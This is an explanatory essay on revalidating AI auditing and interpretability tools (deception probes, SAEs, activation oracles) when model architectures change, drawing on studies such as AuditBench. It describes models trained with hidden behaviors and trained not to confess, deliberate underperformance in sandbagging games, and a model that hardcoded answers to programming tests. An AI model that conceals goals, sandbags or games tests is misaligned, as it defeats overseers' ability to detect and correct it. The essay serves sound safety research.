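Researchers can partly test a tool by training a model to do something specific and checking whether the tool finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from synthetic documents describing it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and had ten guesses at the hidden behavior.

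*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), a smaller study, varied the base model and the training method. The researchers planted three harmless behaviors, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They also trained 96 student models on the outputs of models with the same behaviors. Their tools included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

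| Study | Models | Tool | Behavior found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | All 56 | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| | All 56 | Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| | All 56 | Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| | All 56 | Chat, plus forced openings for many replies | 51.6% |
| | All 56 | Chat, plus text completion from many openings | 58.0% |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Trained directly | Activation oracle | 41.1% |
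| | Students of trained models | Activation oracle | 16.3% |
| | Students of preference-trained models | Activation oracle | 5.6% |

The percentages in the two studies aren't comparable because the studies use different scoring and test different behaviors. In the Llama study, the best tools neither read nor changed activations. Tools that did so helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. For those models, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. When training had explicitly penalized confessions, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

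Some of these failures came from the agent rather than the tool. In one case, a model had hardcoded answers to programming tests. An SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. A developer revalidating a probe or an SAE should score the tool's output directly, as well as the investigation that uses it, because otherwise a better agent could hide a loss of sensitivity in the tool.

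Switching between OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 sometimes changed which training methods produced the most detectable behaviors, and Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a technique validated on one base model needs further evaluation on others. The two models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% is a more serious concern for revalidation because it came from planting the behavior differently, even though the researchers had tried to match how often the models showed it. A developer who planted behaviors differently in the old and new models could see a drop that large even if the tool worked equally well on both.

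A fair test would therefore plant the same behaviors in both models, using several training methods, and match how strongly the models show them. Developers also have to confirm that the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on Qwen3-14B against the unmodified model. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only seven passed. When a tool finds nothing in a model that fails such a check, the result is weak evidence about whether the tool works.

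Planting a behavior in a model can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two models that each showed a planted behavior 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. A tool that flags the second model may be detecting the damage rather than the planted behavior.

Even a clean planted behavior may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reliably found traces of the training in 33 planted models across seven architectures. That is encouraging for transfer between architectures, but according to the paper, the traces are strong because the training was narrow, and ordinary training should leave much weaker ones. The method also compares the model with its original version, which doesn't exist for a newly trained flagship model.

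Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviors that nobody had planted. They asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Activation oracles, SAEs and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had all helped in earlier games with planted behaviors, but in this test none of them improved on reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The agent could read activations but not patch or steer them, so the result doesn't cover causal methods. Still, passing a test with planted behaviors isn't enough to show that a tool will explain natural behavior.

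The British study *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similarly cautious assessment of its own game, in which one team looked for deliberate underperformance among ten models. It describes the benefit as exposing failure modes "rather than providing quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case". Tests with planted behaviors are most useful for finding tools that have stopped working. If a probe misses a strong, verified behavior that it detected in the old model, the developer shouldn't rely on it to detect subtler ones.

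### Several tools, and evidence for the meantime

Requiring two tools for every important claim helps much less if one fault can break both. Suppose two probes independently miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of cases, and there is a probability $c$ of a fault that makes both useless. The chance of missing a case is then

$$c + (1 - c)\,m_1 m_2 .$$

With both shares at 10% and $c$ at 5%, the result is about 6%, nearly all from the shared fault. Two probes that use the same hook to read activations are therefore much weaker evidence than a probe combined with a behavioral test. Adding weak tools can also make an audit worse. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone.

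Until the new tests are complete, the developer has to argue from other evidence. In the earlier example, losing the probe raises the probability of deception from 0.05% back to 1%, so the safety case must still hold at a probability twenty times as high. If it doesn't, the developer could limit the new model to low-stakes uses or keep serving the old one. Anthropic's recent risk ratings are based mainly on behavior, so removing a probe might not change them much, but a safety case like the one Anthropic sketched in 2024 would lose its central argument.

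Counterfactual prompts provide useful evidence in the meantime because they work the same way on any architecture. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script, it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 in 30, so the model had evidently relied on the names. A complete investigation like this costs about one or two dollars. The probe seemed worth having because counterfactual prompts can't show what a model would do in situations nobody thinks to test.

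### Moving a probe and an attribution study

Suppose a developer has two pieces of evidence about a dense model that normalizes each layer's input, like Llama 3: a deception probe on the residual stream and an attribution study of which components write to a refusal direction. The next model uses mixture-of-experts layers and normalizes each layer's output. Both models' residual streams have 4,096 dimensions, so the old probe runs on the new model without raising an error.

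| Item | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | Recheck | The prompts still apply, but the new model's answers need new labels |
| Code that reads activations | Recheck | The same name may refer to a different point in the block |
| Probe weights and alarm threshold | Retrain and recalibrate | The new model has different coordinates and scales |
| Refusal direction | Compute again | The old direction has no meaning in the new coordinates |
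| Attribution formula | Rederive | It ignores output normalization and the experts' gate weights |
| Attribution results | Redo | The old MLPs no longer exist |
| Ablations | Redo with routing frozen and free | Removing a component can change which experts run |
| Staff review of alarms | Recheck | The number and type of alarms may change |

The developer should start with the probe if the safety case relies on it for monitoring. After retraining the probe on the new model's activations, the developer could test it on copies of the new model trained on the old planted models' outputs. Szablewski and colleagues trained students across architectures in the same way, and the resulting models took few resources to make and were hard to detect. The developer should also include some directly trained models so that the test doesn't depend on one method. Recording which experts ran for each miss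 would also help, since the probe may be weaker on text that goes to rarely used experts.

For the attribution study, the correction for heads in OLMo 2 carries over to experts. If $y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x)$ is their combined output, expert $i$ contributes

$$\frac{\gamma}{s(y)} \odot g_i E_i(x).$$

For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1, 0)$ and $\gamma$ is 1. Attention produces $(6, 8)$ and the experts together produce $(1, 1)$. The old formula attributes 86% of the refusal signal to attention. After normalization, attention contributes about 0.85 along the refusal direction and the experts contribute 1, so attention's share is 46%. A developer using the old code would have wrongly concluded that attention contributed more than the experts.

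Suppose that expert A supplied $(0.8, 0)$ of the experts' output and expert B supplied $(0.2, 1)$. A's exact share of the layer's refusal signal is 80%. Removing A while keeping B's weight fixed lowers the signal by 72% rather than 80%, because normalization scales up what remains. If the router instead replaces A with an expert that supplies $(0.5, 0.2)$, the signal falls by 29%. All three numbers are correct, but a claim about what would happen in deployment should be based on the last one.

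If no claim depends on the attribution study, the developer can postpone repeating it. The old study might still suggest hypotheses about the new model, but the safety case shouldn't cite it as evidence.

### Cost, aging tests and simpler designs

Revalidation has to be quick because architectures can change within months. The main comparison in *AuditBench* needed more than 11,000 agent runs, but revalidating one probe takes far less time because the developer can run it directly on the planted models without an agent. The researchers planted each behavior by training a small set of extra weights for a single pass through the data. Writing realistic examples and checking that the behaviors took hold probably takes more effort than the computing. If revalidation still takes longer than the time between releases, the probe can't support the newer model's safety case at launch, though the developer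 can add it later.

Behavioral tests also become outdated, so they can't fully replace interpretability. A more capable model may recognize a test or misbehave in ways the test wasn't designed to catch. Even a current set of scenarios can be narrow. In *AuditBench*, transcripts from an automated auditor's default scenarios helped the agent find excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. For a hidden concern for animal welfare, success fell from 60 runs with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. But behavioral tests don't depend on how the model computes its answers, so a test for inserting security holes into code measures the same behavior in a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model.

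Developers could also choose designs that are easier to inspect. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin before development, when management can still weigh the potential harms of a novel architecture, such as less readable reasoning in exchange for better performance. Barez and colleagues survey several ways to make models interpretable by design, including training them with sparse weights. Bilinear MLPs seem to reduce performance only slightly, but other choices reduce it more. For example, a company that avoided recurrent layers would give up their benchmark gains and be at a disadvantage against competitors that used them.

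Companies could make smaller concessions that don't reduce performance. They could expose the product of a gated neuron's two signals as a separate module, record router scores by default, and let interpretability researchers work on small test versions of a new architecture. Qwen's developers compared their designs on test models before building the final one. If researchers planted behaviors in such models and adapted their tools to the new architecture, they could finish much of the rederivation before the large model was trained, then retrain the probe and run the final tests during the release period.
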